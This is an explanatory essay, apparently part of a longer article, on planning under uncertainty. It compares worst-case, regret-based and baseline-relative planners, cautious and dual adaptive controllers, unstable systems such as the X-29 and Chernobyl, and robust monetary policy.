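They tested the easier version in a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop has room for 20 items and expects about ten customers a day, but on some days a rush brings 20. A planner with a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, did about as well as one that knew the probability of a rush. Planners that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

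The simulated rushes occurred independently, as the bound assumes. Real rushes often share a cause, such as a holiday, and a small budget offers little protection against a week of them. The right budget also depends on the length of the task. A budget of three is too small in 1.6 per cent of attempts at the 20-step task, but in about 30 per cent at a 56-step task, the longest that this planner would attempt.

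### Less pessimistic uncertainty sets

Recent work looks for other ways to limit Nature that keep the planning problem solvable. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* limits the total distance between the actions' probabilities and their estimates, so Nature must share one budget among all the actions available in a state. With two actions and a limit of 0.2, Nature can shift one action's probabilities by 0.2 or both by 0.1, whereas separate limits would let it shift both by 0.2. The paper shows that, for many limits of this kind, the planner can compute each update by solving a small number of simple, highly structured problems. Sharing the budget removes some of the pessimism about actions within a state, but it doesn't reduce the pessimism that builds up from one state to the next.

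Another option is to let many states depend on the same few uncertain quantities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes one such approach, d-rectangularity, which suits problems with a linear structure and works even when there are very many states. In the flooding example, the planner would treat the drain as the single uncertain quantity instead of giving each day its own uncertain chance of flooding.

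*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* keeps rectangular sets but offers several, some fitting the coupled set more closely than others. A closer fit can require solving a linear programme for every state and action in each iteration, while plain ranges allow a faster search. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops rectangularity for uncertain rewards because rectangular sets lead to conservative solutions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares box-shaped sets with more flexible shapes for agents that learn from fixed data.

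All of these methods change only the set and leave the worst-case objective as it was, so the planner can still end up waiting.

### Training against an opponent

When a task is too complicated for an explicit uncertainty set, engineers can train an agent against a second, learned agent that interferes with it. The trained agent often becomes more cautious but still acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that simulated walkers trained this way adopt gaits with a lower centre of gravity. However, the method offers no formal guarantee.

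The outcome depends on how strong the opponent is. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a simulated hopping robot against an opponent that pushed on its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the opponent's strength from a tenth of the robot's to match it. At equal strength, the opponent could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

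The same thing happened in mazes, where the opponent placed the walls, the goal and the agent. An opponent rewarded only for lowering the agent's score does best by walling off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

Dennis and colleagues therefore rewarded the opponent for regret instead, in a method they call PAIRED. They trained another agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes, and set the opponent's reward to the antagonist's score minus the first agent's. The opponent gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the first agent can't yet, so the mazes get harder as the first agent improves.

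They then tested the agents in mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against the pure worst-case opponent. In another, called Maze, the figures were 18 and 0 per cent. Agents trained with randomly placed walls never succeeded in either. An 18 per cent success rate is still poor, but the comparison clearly shows how a worst-case opponent can stop an agent from learning.

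### Does minimising regret remove the pull towards waiting?

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret, the rule that minimises the largest regret, selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, if such a policy exists and outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures. The worst-case rule may not select such a policy, because one environment where success is impossible can produce a tie, like the universal flood in the delivery robot's table.

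The 20-step task doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the right choice depends on conditions the planner doesn't know. Minimising regret still reduces the bias towards waiting, but doesn't remove it. The maximum regret from waiting is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, if no step turns out to be bad. The maximum regret from attempting the task is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, if every step does. A planner that minimises maximum regret therefore attempts the task, even with the full rectangular set. It would attempt tasks of up to 27 steps, about twice the worst-case planner's limit of 13, and wait for anything longer.

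Minimizing regret can also make a planner too willing to act. If someone adds a model in which no step ever fails, the largest possible regret from waiting rises to 0.5, while the largest possible regret from attempting the task is always slightly less. The planner would then attempt a task of any length, even one with a thousand steps that is almost certain to fail. Adding the same model would not change a worst-case planner's choice. Builders who switch to regret therefore have to be careful about which optimistic models they include, as well as which pessimistic ones.

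### Improving on an existing policy

A company with a working policy may want to replace it only with one guaranteed to do at least as well. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that a common test for this is far too strict. The test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible value exceeds the best possible value of the existing policy, or baseline.

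In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state. Both policies then go through the same uncertain state, which yields either 10 or −10. The test compares the new policy's worst value, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, so it rejects the new policy even though that policy earns 1 more in both cases. The test would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself.

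Petrik and colleagues instead choose the policy that solves

maximise over π: { min over M in the uncertainty set of [ V(π, M) − V(baseline, M) ] }

The planner now compares both policies under the same model, so the uncertain 10 or −10 cancels out and the planner adopts the new policy. The baseline scores 0 compared with itself, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the baseline as long as the true model is in the set. The planner can also improve the policy in some states and leave it unchanged in others where the data are poor.

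Sometimes a planner must randomise to guarantee an improvement. In another of their examples, the baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Neither beats the baseline in both models, so a planner restricted to fixed choices can't guarantee any gain and may as well keep the baseline. Choosing between the two alternatives by coin toss earns ½ more than the baseline on average in both models.

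Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. As a shortcut, they assume that the model predicts the baseline's consequences perfectly and then solve an ordinary robust problem. In a simulation of trading energy with a battery, the shortcut did best in most cases. It also did well in a simulation of customers using a website, where a planner that treated its fitted model as correct could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

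The shortcut is reasonable in that the data usually come from running the baseline. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for how wide the uncertainty around an action must be. For a problem with ten states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, the probabilities for an action with 10,000 trials can be off by a total of 0.05. With six trials, the margin exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two probability distributions. Six trials therefore rule out nothing, and Nature can give the barely tested action any transition probabilities.

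Comparing with a baseline helps when both policies share the same uncertainty, but it doesn't change the decision in the 20-step task. If the baseline is waiting, which is worth 0.5 in every model, then attempting the task is worth 0.14 less in the worst model, so the planner waits, as the worst-case planner did.

Comparing options with a baseline can make matters worse for the delivery robot. Suppose that waiting in the depot is the baseline and that the set contains the first four models, including the one in which the depot is about to flood. The usual route beats waiting by 5, 4 and 28 in three models, but loses by 2 in the model where the route is badly delayed. The new route loses by 20 in two models. No option beats waiting in all four models, so the robot stays in the depot. An ordinary worst-case planner with the same models would leave, and so would one that minimises regret. The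 guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline gives little protection when the baseline is dangerous. The shortcut of assuming that the model predicts waiting perfectly can add to the danger, because it removes the flood from the set if the depot has stayed dry throughout the data.

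## Feedback controllers that turn themselves off, and systems that cannot be left alone

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the output of a system, called the *plant*, and adjusts an input to keep that output near a target, as a thermostat does by switching a heater on and off. The controller's null action is to set the input to zero, and how dangerous that is depends on the plant. An unheated room cools slowly, but some aircraft tumble within seconds if their controllers stop working.

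### Caution that prevents learning

Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, analyses a very simple plant:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

Here y is the distance from the target, u is the input, e is random noise, and b is the effect of one unit of input. The controller doesn't know b and has to estimate it. Suppose its estimate is b′, with variance p. If the estimate were exact, the input −y/b′ would bring the output back to the target in one step, apart from the noise. A *cautious* controller allows for error in the estimate by minimising the expected squared output at the next step:

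(y + b′u)² + p u² + noise variance

The term p u² appears because a larger input magnifies any error in b′. The best input is

u = −b′ y / (b′² + p)

which has the same form as the economist William Brainard's formula for economic policy. With b′ = 0.5 and p = 1, the gain (the size of the input per unit of output) is 0.4. A controller that treated the estimate as exact would use a gain of 2.

For a single step, the caution is sensible. Ignoring the noise, a gain of 0.4 lowers the expected squared output from y² to 0.8y², while a gain of 2 raises it to 4y². If the controller kept using a gain of 2, the output would diverge unless b were between 0 and 1. If b is normally distributed with this mean and variance, it has only a 38 per cent chance of being in that range.

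The trouble comes at later steps. The controller learns about b only by seeing what its inputs do, and the noise hides the effect of a small input. If the noise has a variance of 1, each step updates the variance of the estimate by

1 / p(new) = 1 / p + u²

With an output of 1, the cautious input lowers p from 1 to 0.86, while the bolder input lowers it to 0.2. If b also drifts, p rises between measurements. Suppose the drift adds 0.3 per step and, for simplicity, the output stays at 1 and the estimate at 0.5. After ten steps of cautious control, p has risen to 2.3 and the gain has fallen to 0.19. Greater uncertainty weakens the input, the weaker input yields less information, and the uncertainty grows further. With the bolder input, p settles at about 0.46.

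Control engineers call this loop the *turn-off phenomenon*, and Wittenmark (1971) wrote a report about it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. According to Ritschel's university lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), it usually occurs when b or the input is small. This is because, in the formulas above, one cautious step can lower p by at most b′²y², however large p becomes. In the example that limit is 0.25, so a drift of 0.3 always exceeds the reduction. The controller learns least when the output is close to its target. Once the input has faded, the output wanders until it is far enough from the target to trigger a large input again, which can produce long quiet spells broken by bursts.

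Turn-off can also happen when b is constant. The variance never rises in that case, but an unlucky estimate near zero is enough to shut down the input. With b′ = 0.05 and p = 1, the gain is only 0.05, and the controller takes a long time to correct the estimate. Ritschel considers cautious control useful when the plant's parameters are constant or nearly so, but generally unsuitable for plants that vary over time.

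The trap arises because the controller minimises expected loss only one step ahead. Information has no value at the last step of a task, and this controller treats every step as the last. The calculation involves no worst case, so the trap isn't peculiar to worst-case planning.

### Probing on purpose

A controller that plans further ahead can take the value of information into account. The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* in 1960 for choosing each input both for its effect on the output and for what it will reveal about the plant. A dual controller sometimes *probes*, meaning it disturbs the plant to learn about it.

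Åström reports that, on the plant above, the optimal dual controller uses larger inputs than either of the other controllers when the estimate is poor and the output is moderately far from its target. When the output is very far off, it acts much like the cautious controller, perhaps because even a cautious input is then large enough to be informative. In a simulation where b varied tenfold in size and changed sign, the dual controller had little difficulty, and switched between caution and probing as b passed through zero.

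Uncertainty can therefore call for stronger action as well as weaker. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) classifies control problems by which effect dominates. One project in the report concerns a missile interceptor that steers partly to gather information that would help it tell its target from a decoy.

The exact solution is rarely practical. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls it computationally intractable and notes that many approximations start from the cautious controller and add some form of probing. Ritschel lists several. The simplest sets a minimum size for the input. Another rewards the controller for reducing its uncertainty, and for the plant above one version gives

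u = −b′ y / (b′² − ρp)

where ρ sets the strength of the reward. Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, and setting it to 0 gives the one that treats its estimate as exact. A positive ρ gives a larger input than either. With b′ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the gains are 1.4 for ρ = −1, 2 for ρ = 0 and 3.3 for ρ = 1. The reward has to stay modest, because once ρp exceeds b′², the formula pushes the output in what the controller's own estimate says is the wrong direction.

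Engineers can also confine the probing to a separate tuning mode. In the method Åström describes, a relay temporarily replaces the controller and switches the input between +d and −d whenever the output crosses its target. This makes the output oscillate with amplitude a, and the plant's gain at that frequency is approximately πa/(4d). An operator or a program can use this gain and the period of the oscillation to choose the controller's settings. The disturbance is brief, and the operator decides when it happens.

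Helicopters gave engineers a practical reason to study turn-off. A controller can reduce a helicopter's vibration by making small, rapid changes to the pitch of the rotor blades, but it must first estimate how the vibration responds. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated a simplified linear version of this problem with constant but unknown responses. The cautious controller turned off in many instances, but their dual controller, which corrects the cautious formula for the effect of uncertainty on future performance, did not. The dual controller also outperformed both the cautious controller and one that treated its estimates as exact, by a statistically significant margin. Mookerjee (1988), in *Dual adaptive control*, adds that the cautious controller's estimates converged slowly. In a related study, *An investigation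 of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*, the cautious controller sometimes left an unacceptable amount of vibration.

Other helicopter studies disagree about whether caution helps. Leyland (1992), in *Comparison of Three Controllers Applied to Helicopter Vibration*, tested the same three types of controller on a randomly generated plant, with poor starting estimates, faster drift and up to 120 per cent measurement noise. With few exceptions, the controller that treated its estimates as exact did best. The other two matched it only when their uncertainty terms were too small to matter. Leyland suspected that these terms were too crude because they used one measure of uncertainty for all twelve vibration outputs, which had little in common in a random plant. An earlier study with a detailed helicopter simulation had found no clear advantage for any of the three. *Evaluation of the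 effect of vibration nonlinearity on convergence behavior* found that caution was important when the vibration responded nonlinearly. Turn-off is a risk of cautious control, but it is hard to say how often it would matter in an actual helicopter.

### A worst-case controller that probes

Worst-case controllers can also probe if they plan far enough ahead. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) considers a plant whose response to the input is uncertain even in sign, so a positive input might push the plant in either direction. The controller must plan for the worst combination of response and disturbances. If the plant is unstable, no fixed linear controller can stabilize it for both signs, because any setting that works for one makes the plant more unstable for the other.

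Rantzer's controller estimates the response from past data. When the sign of the response is still unclear from the data, the controller randomises the input, like the coin toss in Grand-Clément's example, so that Nature gains nothing by choosing one sign over the other. Once it has enough data, it stops randomising and acts as if its estimate were exact. Rantzer proves that the expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance for every response in the uncertainty set.

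In a simulation of an unstable plant, the controller did nothing for the first three steps because the plant was in a region where exploring wasn't worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the response.

The instability forces the controller to learn. If the plant settles well enough by itself, the controller in Rantzer's proof keeps the input at zero forever, since that already meets the guarantee. The result so far covers only plants with one input, and it requires the plant's behavior without input to be known in advance. Rantzer's earlier *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) covered a narrower case in which only the sign of the response was unknown.

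A much older method handles an unknown sign without estimating anything. Åström describes a rule by the mathematician Roger Nussbaum in which the gain alternates between positive and negative values in growing swings until the output settles. It works in theory, but Åström warns that it can produce violent control actions.

### Guarding against errors that cannot happen

Unlike an adaptive controller, which reduces its uncertainty as it runs, a *robust* controller keeps the same settings and has to work for every plant in its uncertainty set. To check this, engineers treat the real plant as a model plus an unknown error, and ask how large the error can get before the feedback loop becomes unstable.

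The *small-gain test* is a simple way to check that a feedback loop is stable despite error in the model. A signal travelling round the loop passes through the known part, which amplifies it by at most a factor of m, and then through the error, which amplifies it by at most δ. If both parts are stable and m × δ is below 1, the signal shrinks on every trip and dies out. The test uses only the size of the error, so it treats all errors of the same size alike.

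The lumped test can be far too strict when the loop carries several signals. Suppose there are two, and the known part of the loop is the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0.01, 0). This matrix multiplies the second signal by 10 to produce the first, and multiplies the first by 0.01 to produce the second. The largest amplification is 10, so the test allows only errors smaller than 0.1. An error of 0.1 could destabilise the loop if it leaked the first signal into the second, because the signal would then return at its original size (10 × 0.1 = 1) and never die out.

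Now suppose that the errors come from two separate actuators, and that each distorts only its own signal, by factors δ₁ and δ₂. A signal can then return to where it started only by passing through both links and both errors, which multiplies it by

10 × δ₂ × 0.01 × δ₁ = 0.1 δ₁ δ₂

If the two errors are equally large, each can reach √10, or about 3.16, before this product reaches 1. That is nearly 32 times the limit from the lumped test. If each actuator is accurate to within 20 per cent, a designer using the lumped test rejects the controller, even though it can tolerate errors about sixteen times that size.

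The *structured singular value* builds this knowledge into the test. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error with the right structure that destabilises the loop. In the example it is 0.316, compared with 10 for the lumped measure. Engineers often estimate it by changing units. Measuring the first signal in units about 32 times larger turns both 10 and 0.01 into 0.316. The actuators' proportional errors stay the same, and the small-gain test now gives the correct limit of 3.16. In larger problems, rescaling may remove only part of the conservatism.

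Like the rectangular sets in robust Markov decision processes, the lumped test guards against combinations of errors that can't occur. If a controller fails the test, the designer often has to make it weaker or slower. Åström gives the example of a plant that responds after an uncertain delay. To keep the resulting uncertainty in the feedback's timing within 20 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, the controller's response speed can't exceed 0.35 radians divided by the range of possible delays. If the delay varies by 0.1 seconds, the limit is 3.5 radians per second. If the designer allows for a variation of 0.5 seconds to be safe, the limit falls to 0.7 radians per second. On a plant that settles by itself, this caution makes control sluggish.

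### When turning the controller down is the dangerous move

An unstable plant runs away from its target unless something pushes it back. A simple example is

dx/dt = x + b u

Without any input, the deviation x doubles about every 0.7 seconds. With the input u = −Kx, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − bK)x, so the deviation shrinks only if bK is above 1. If b may be as low as 0.5, K must exceed 2. Suppose the controller uses K = 2.5, and an engineer who worries about the uncertainty in b halves K to 1.25. If b is in fact 0.5, the deviation doubles every 1.8 seconds. A worst-case planner whose set of models includes b = 0.5 would avoid this mistake, because the weakest response is the worst case and requires a stronger input.

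The cautious formula can fail here as well. If Åström's plant multiplied its output by 1.5 at every step, the cautious gain with b′ = 0.5 and p = 1 would be 0.6. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the output would grow by 20 per cent per step. The inputs would grow with it, and the controller would learn more about b from these larger inputs. The controller may then recover, as long as its actuators can still supply a large enough input.

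In the continuous example, suppose that b is 0.5 and the input can't exceed 1 in either direction. The strongest possible push is then 0.5, and once x passes 0.5, no controller can bring it back. If x starts at 0.1 and the controller does nothing, x reaches 0.5 in 1.6 seconds, so waiting for better information is safe only for that long.

The control engineer Gunter Stein argues in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture (Stein, 1989) later published as an article (Stein, 2003), that unstable plants are measurably harder to control. He adds that people's safety depends on the plants' controllers working, and that limited actuators can stabilise the plants only within a certain region.

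Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted instability in return for better aerodynamics. At worst, an uncorrected pitching motion doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

Feedback can't suppress disturbances at every frequency. If it reduces their effect at some frequencies, it increases it at others, and instability raises the total that the designer has to put somewhere. For an aircraft like the X-29, the smallest achievable peak in this amplification is approximately

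exp[ (πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ ]

where p is now the growth rate of the instability, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the controller should work well, and Ωₐ is the highest frequency at which the hardware still responds predictably. Stein's figures for the X-29 were 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, which give a peak of about 1.7. A stable aircraft with the same hardware could manage 1.08. Several design teams argued over why they couldn't meet the military's safety margins before they realised that no controller could. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption, and completed 374 test flights without incident.

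Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis at NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. The figure of 40 was about right, but it came mainly from the actuators and the control law. Stein had attributed it to the airframe and the computer. Grauer considers the formula too imprecise for detailed design. The same models give the range of gains that keep the aircraft stable, shown here as multiples of the design value.

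| Speed | Uncorrected motion doubles in | Main controller | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26 | 0.46 s | 0.33 to 4.7 | 0.47 to 10 |
| Mach 0.70 | 0.23 s | 0.37 to 2.5 | 0.40 to 3.1 |
| Mach 0.90 | 0.13 s | 0.46 to 1.8 | 0.61 to 2.1 |

At Mach 0.90, the aircraft would have become unstable if the backup controller's gain had fallen by 39 per cent or had more than doubled.

An aircraft like the X-29 couldn't use switching off its controller as a fallback, so it carried three digital control channels and three simpler analogue ones as backup. With three channels, the two that agree can outvote one that fails. In general, surviving f failures this way takes 2f + 1 channels. Voting doesn't help if every channel has the same design error, so the backup used different hardware and control laws.

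A working controller can still lose control of an unstable aircraft if the actuators reach their limits. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small commands caused no trouble, but slightly larger ones required the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft diverged. Sweden's unstable Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 after oscillations involving such limits, and again in 1993 after engineers had redesigned the control laws.

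### Chernobyl

At the Chernobyl nuclear plant, low power was the dangerous state. Stein explains that steam in this type of reactor strengthened the reaction, which then produced more steam. At the normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this one, but at low power the reactor was unstable. The operating rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts.

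On the night of the accident in April 1986, the operators had reduced the power to about that level for an electrical test. During a changeover between sensors, an operator neglected to switch on the automatic power control, and the output fell to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, leaving only six to eight in the reactor when the rules required at least 30. They also disabled several circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the test cut off steam to a turbine, steam built up in the reactor. The controller inserted its rods at full speed, but they were too slow to control power that was doubling in less than half a second.

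Stein believes that until shortly before the test began, an automatic shutdown could have saved the reactor if the operators had left the shutdown circuits on. He also blames the designers, who knew that the reactor was unstable at low power but relied on a written rule rather than hardware to keep the operators from running it there. His account is based on a 1986 seminar, so it doesn't reflect later investigations.

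## Central banks: when planning for the worst means acting more

A central bank has much the same problem as the cautious controller that turns itself off. It raises interest rates to bring inflation down without knowing exactly how much a given rise will lower it. In 1967 Brainard worked out how a policymaker should respond if it can put probabilities on the possible effects, and his formula has the same form as the controller's. Later economists studied a policymaker that can't assign those probabilities and plans for the worst instead. Some found that it should act more forcefully than one with no doubts.

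### Brainard's attenuation principle

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out Brainard's model in one equation:

y = x − k r

Here y is how far inflation ends up above its target, x is how far above target it would end up if the bank did nothing, r is the rise in the interest rate, and k is how much each point of that rise lowers inflation. With x = 3 and k = 1, the bank sets r to 3 and hits the target.

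Now suppose the bank knows only that k has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and that the harm from a miss grows with its square. The expected loss is

(3 − r)² + 0.5 r²

where the second term penalises a large rise, as in the cautious controller's formula. A response of 3 hits the target on average but has an expected loss of 4.5. Doing nothing has a loss of 9. The best response is 2, with a loss of 3. In general,

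r = x / (k + variance / k)

Economists call this Brainard's *attenuation principle*. A policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works should use less of it, although under this formula the response never reaches zero. Uncertainty about x doesn't reduce the response, because the choice of r doesn't affect that uncertainty.

The principle appeals to central bankers. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), explained a decision in 2019 by saying "in a dark room you move with tiny steps" (quoted in Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020, *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*).

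### The jump to zero

A bank that can't put probabilities on k may still know its range, and can choose the response with the smallest worst-case miss. The table compares that response with Brainard's, calculated as if every value in the range were equally likely, again with x = 3.

| Range of k | Brainard's response | Worst-case response | Largest miss under the worst-case response |
|---|---|---|---|
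| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, a response of 3 leaves inflation 1.5 too high if k is 0.5 and 1.5 too low if k is 1.5. A smaller response would leave inflation even higher in the first case, and a larger one would push it even lower in the second. The same reasoning applies to the second row, so the worst-case planner responds as if it knew that k was 1, while Brainard's policymaker responds less.

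In the last row, a rate rise might push inflation up. Any rise then risks a miss of more than 3, while doing nothing limits the miss to 3, so the planner leaves the rate unchanged. This fits the condition that Montiel Olea and colleagues found for keeping the status quo, because doing nothing misses by 3 for every k, including values at which a rate rise can't help.

A response of 3 could miss the target by 3.3 at worst, so doing nothing improves the worst case by only 0.3. But the planner then gives up hitting the target exactly if k is 1, its best estimate. Barlevy sees a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in letting small differences in one extreme case decide the policy.

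The planner also partly invents the edge of the range. Barlevy contrasts the bank with a hiker who wakes up in a forest exactly a mile from a straight road but has forgotten which way it lies. Geometry determines the hiker's possibilities, and the best worst-case route is guaranteed to reach the road within about 6.4 miles. (A hiker who stays put never reaches it, so here worst-case planning clearly favours action.) The bank has to estimate its range from noisy data and may be unable to tell whether the lowest possible k is 0.1 or −0.1, even though its response is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

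If k is certainly positive, the worst-case response is x divided by the midpoint of k's range. A range that isn't centred on the best estimate can therefore make the response larger or smaller than the best estimate alone would imply. With a best estimate of 1 and a range from 0.5 to 2.5, the response is 2, because the main danger is that policy proves too strong. With a range from 0.2 to 1.2, the response is 4.3, because the main danger is that policy proves too weak.

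### Shocks that may last

The bank may also be unsure how long a rise in inflation will persist. In another of Barlevy's models, a fraction ρ of each shock carries over into the next period, and a new random shock comes on top. The bank knows what interest rates do (k = 1) but has to set them before it sees the current shock. It responds with a fixed multiple a of the previous one. If it knew ρ, it would set a equal to ρ. Otherwise, its error adds an average loss per period of

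(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

times the variance of the new shocks. The denominator shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because lasting shocks pile up and the same error in a then does more damage.

Suppose ρ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If a is set to the midpoint, 0.5, it is off by 0.3 at either end, but the loss is 0.25 if ρ is 0.8 and only 0.09 if ρ is 0.2. The worst-case planner therefore raises a to 0.57, where the two losses are equal. If the best guess is still 0.5 but the range runs from 0.3 to 0.9, a rises to 0.71. In both cases the planner responds more strongly than a bank that was certain of its best guess.

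This stronger response has little to do with pessimism. A bank that treated every value from 0.2 to 0.8 as equally likely and minimised its average loss would set a to 0.55, which is also above the midpoint. Barlevy concludes that whether uncertainty calls for a stronger or weaker response depends on asymmetries in the problem. When the bank is unsure how strongly its policy affects the economy, a larger response increases its exposure to that risk, and doing nothing avoids it. When the bank is unsure how long a shock will last, underreacting to a lasting shock does more harm than overreacting to a brief one. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, adds that several economists had found reasons for stronger action under uncertainty without planning for the worst.

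The example is restrictive because the bank can never change a. A bank that watched the shocks for long enough could estimate ρ and would have less need to guard against the whole range.

It also matters what the bank is supposed to be acting on. In Barlevy's simplified version of a model by Marc Giannoni, the bank wants to keep both inflation and output near their targets, and

inflation = λ × output + x

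where output is measured from its normal level. With x = 3, λ = 1 and equal weight on the two squared misses, the bank lets inflation rise by 1.5 and pushes output down by 1.5. If λ might be as low as 0.5, lowering inflation could cost twice as much output. The worst-case planner assumes that it will, and lets inflation rise by 2.4. Economists have described this policy as aggressive because it holds output steadier, but someone worried about inflation could fairly call it timid.

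### What estimated models show

The same split appears in models fitted to real economies. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) uses two equations estimated on American data. *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen) uses an American model in which people look ahead. *Stochastic Optimization and Worst-Case Analysis in Monetary Policy Design* (Rustem, Wieland and Zakovic, 2005) uses a model of the euro area. The table shows how far the central bank eventually raises its interest rate, in percentage points, for each point of inflation above target.

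| Study | What the bank is unsure about | Response if the model is known | Worst-case response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onatski and Stock | Any mix of shocks and model errors | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Onatski and Stock | Model errors that vary over time | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Tetlow and von zur Muehlen | Any mix of shocks and model errors | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Tetlow and von zur Muehlen | A one-off shift in the model's coefficients | 6.6 | 2.1 |
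| Rustem and colleagues | The effect of interest rates | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Rustem and colleagues | All coefficients and shocks | 2.9 | 5.0 |

(The table adds 1 to the figures of Rustem and colleagues, who state them for the interest rate minus inflation. Their first row is for a bank that cares only about inflation, and their second for one that cares equally about output.)

Onatski and Stock explain the strong responses by a particularly bad combination: the economy is unstable without control, and monetary policy has almost no effect on it. As with the unstable plant, the worst case is then the one where control has the least effect, and it calls for the strongest response. In their model, inflation doesn't return to target by itself, and holding the interest rate fixed while inflation rises makes it rise further. If the rate stays at 4 per cent while inflation rises from 2 to 6 per cent, the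 real cost of borrowing falls from 2 to −2 per cent. Cheaper borrowing raises demand, which pushes inflation higher. The model is unstable if the bank raises its rate by less than one percentage point for each point of inflation.

Both American studies found that responses weaken as the possible errors become more specific. When Onatski and Stock allowed only errors that stay constant over time, the response to inflation fell towards 1. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen got responses between 1.1 and 3.2 for specific errors in the model, much closer to the 2.6 they estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour. Their abstract groups one-off shifts with the uncertainties that call for stronger action, but their detailed results show that these shifts call for weaker action.

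Part of this weakening may come from a change of objective. For errors in the model alone, both studies mostly looked for the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest possible errors, rather than the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Such a rule can perform much worse if the estimated model is right. In that case, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's results give a loss of 17.3 for the rule that guards against one-off shifts in all the coefficients, compared with 3.8 for the rule designed on the assumption that the model is right.

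Rustem and colleagues are only partly right to present their results as a defence of caution. Widening the ranges for all the coefficients from half a standard error to one and a half makes the worst-case planner more cautious, lowering its response from 5.6 to 3.8. But 3.8 is still well above the response of 2.7 from a bank that minimises its expected loss under the estimated uncertainty.

They also calculate that, with ranges of one standard error, worst-case planning lowers the largest possible loss from 160 to 100 and raises the expected loss from 17 to 23. The increase is equivalent to adding 0.2 percentage points to the standard deviation of inflation. Rustem and colleagues suggest that central bankers use such figures to choose a range for which they can accept the increase in expected loss. This is practical advice, but the range then depends on that increase as well as on what the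 bank believes could happen.

### Schnabel's case against caution

In August 2022, with inflation high on both sides of the Atlantic, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's executive board told a conference at Jackson Hole that central banks should act forcefully. Her speech, *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022), describes two paths. On the cautious path, central banks treat monetary policy as unsuited to inflation caused by supply shocks, such as the war in Ukraine. On the determined path, which Schnabel called the "robust control" approach, they respond more strongly, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment.

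Her first reason was uncertainty about how long inflation would last. She accepted Brainard's principle for uncertainty about the effects of policy, but argued that it fails when persistence is in doubt, because underestimating persistence costs more than overestimating it. It then matters little whether supply or demand caused the inflation. (She named another exception, when interest rates are close to the lowest level they can reach and the economy needs a swift cut.)

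She also worried that hesitation could make people doubt that the bank would ever bring inflation back to its 2 per cent target. Consumers' average forecast for inflation three years ahead had risen from 3 to almost 5 per cent within a year. Her final concern was that delay could let inflation become entrenched. Removing it could then require a deeper recession than in the 1980s, because economies had become less sensitive to interest rates and inflation less sensitive to weak demand.

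The first argument is sound within its limits, and it doesn't depend on worst-case planning, since a bank that averages over the possibilities also responds more when it is unsure how persistent inflation will be. The "robust control" label is more debatable. Schnabel accepted the risk of higher unemployment to avoid entrenched inflation. A planner whose uncertainty set also included a severe recession caused by the rate rises might have chosen the cautious path.

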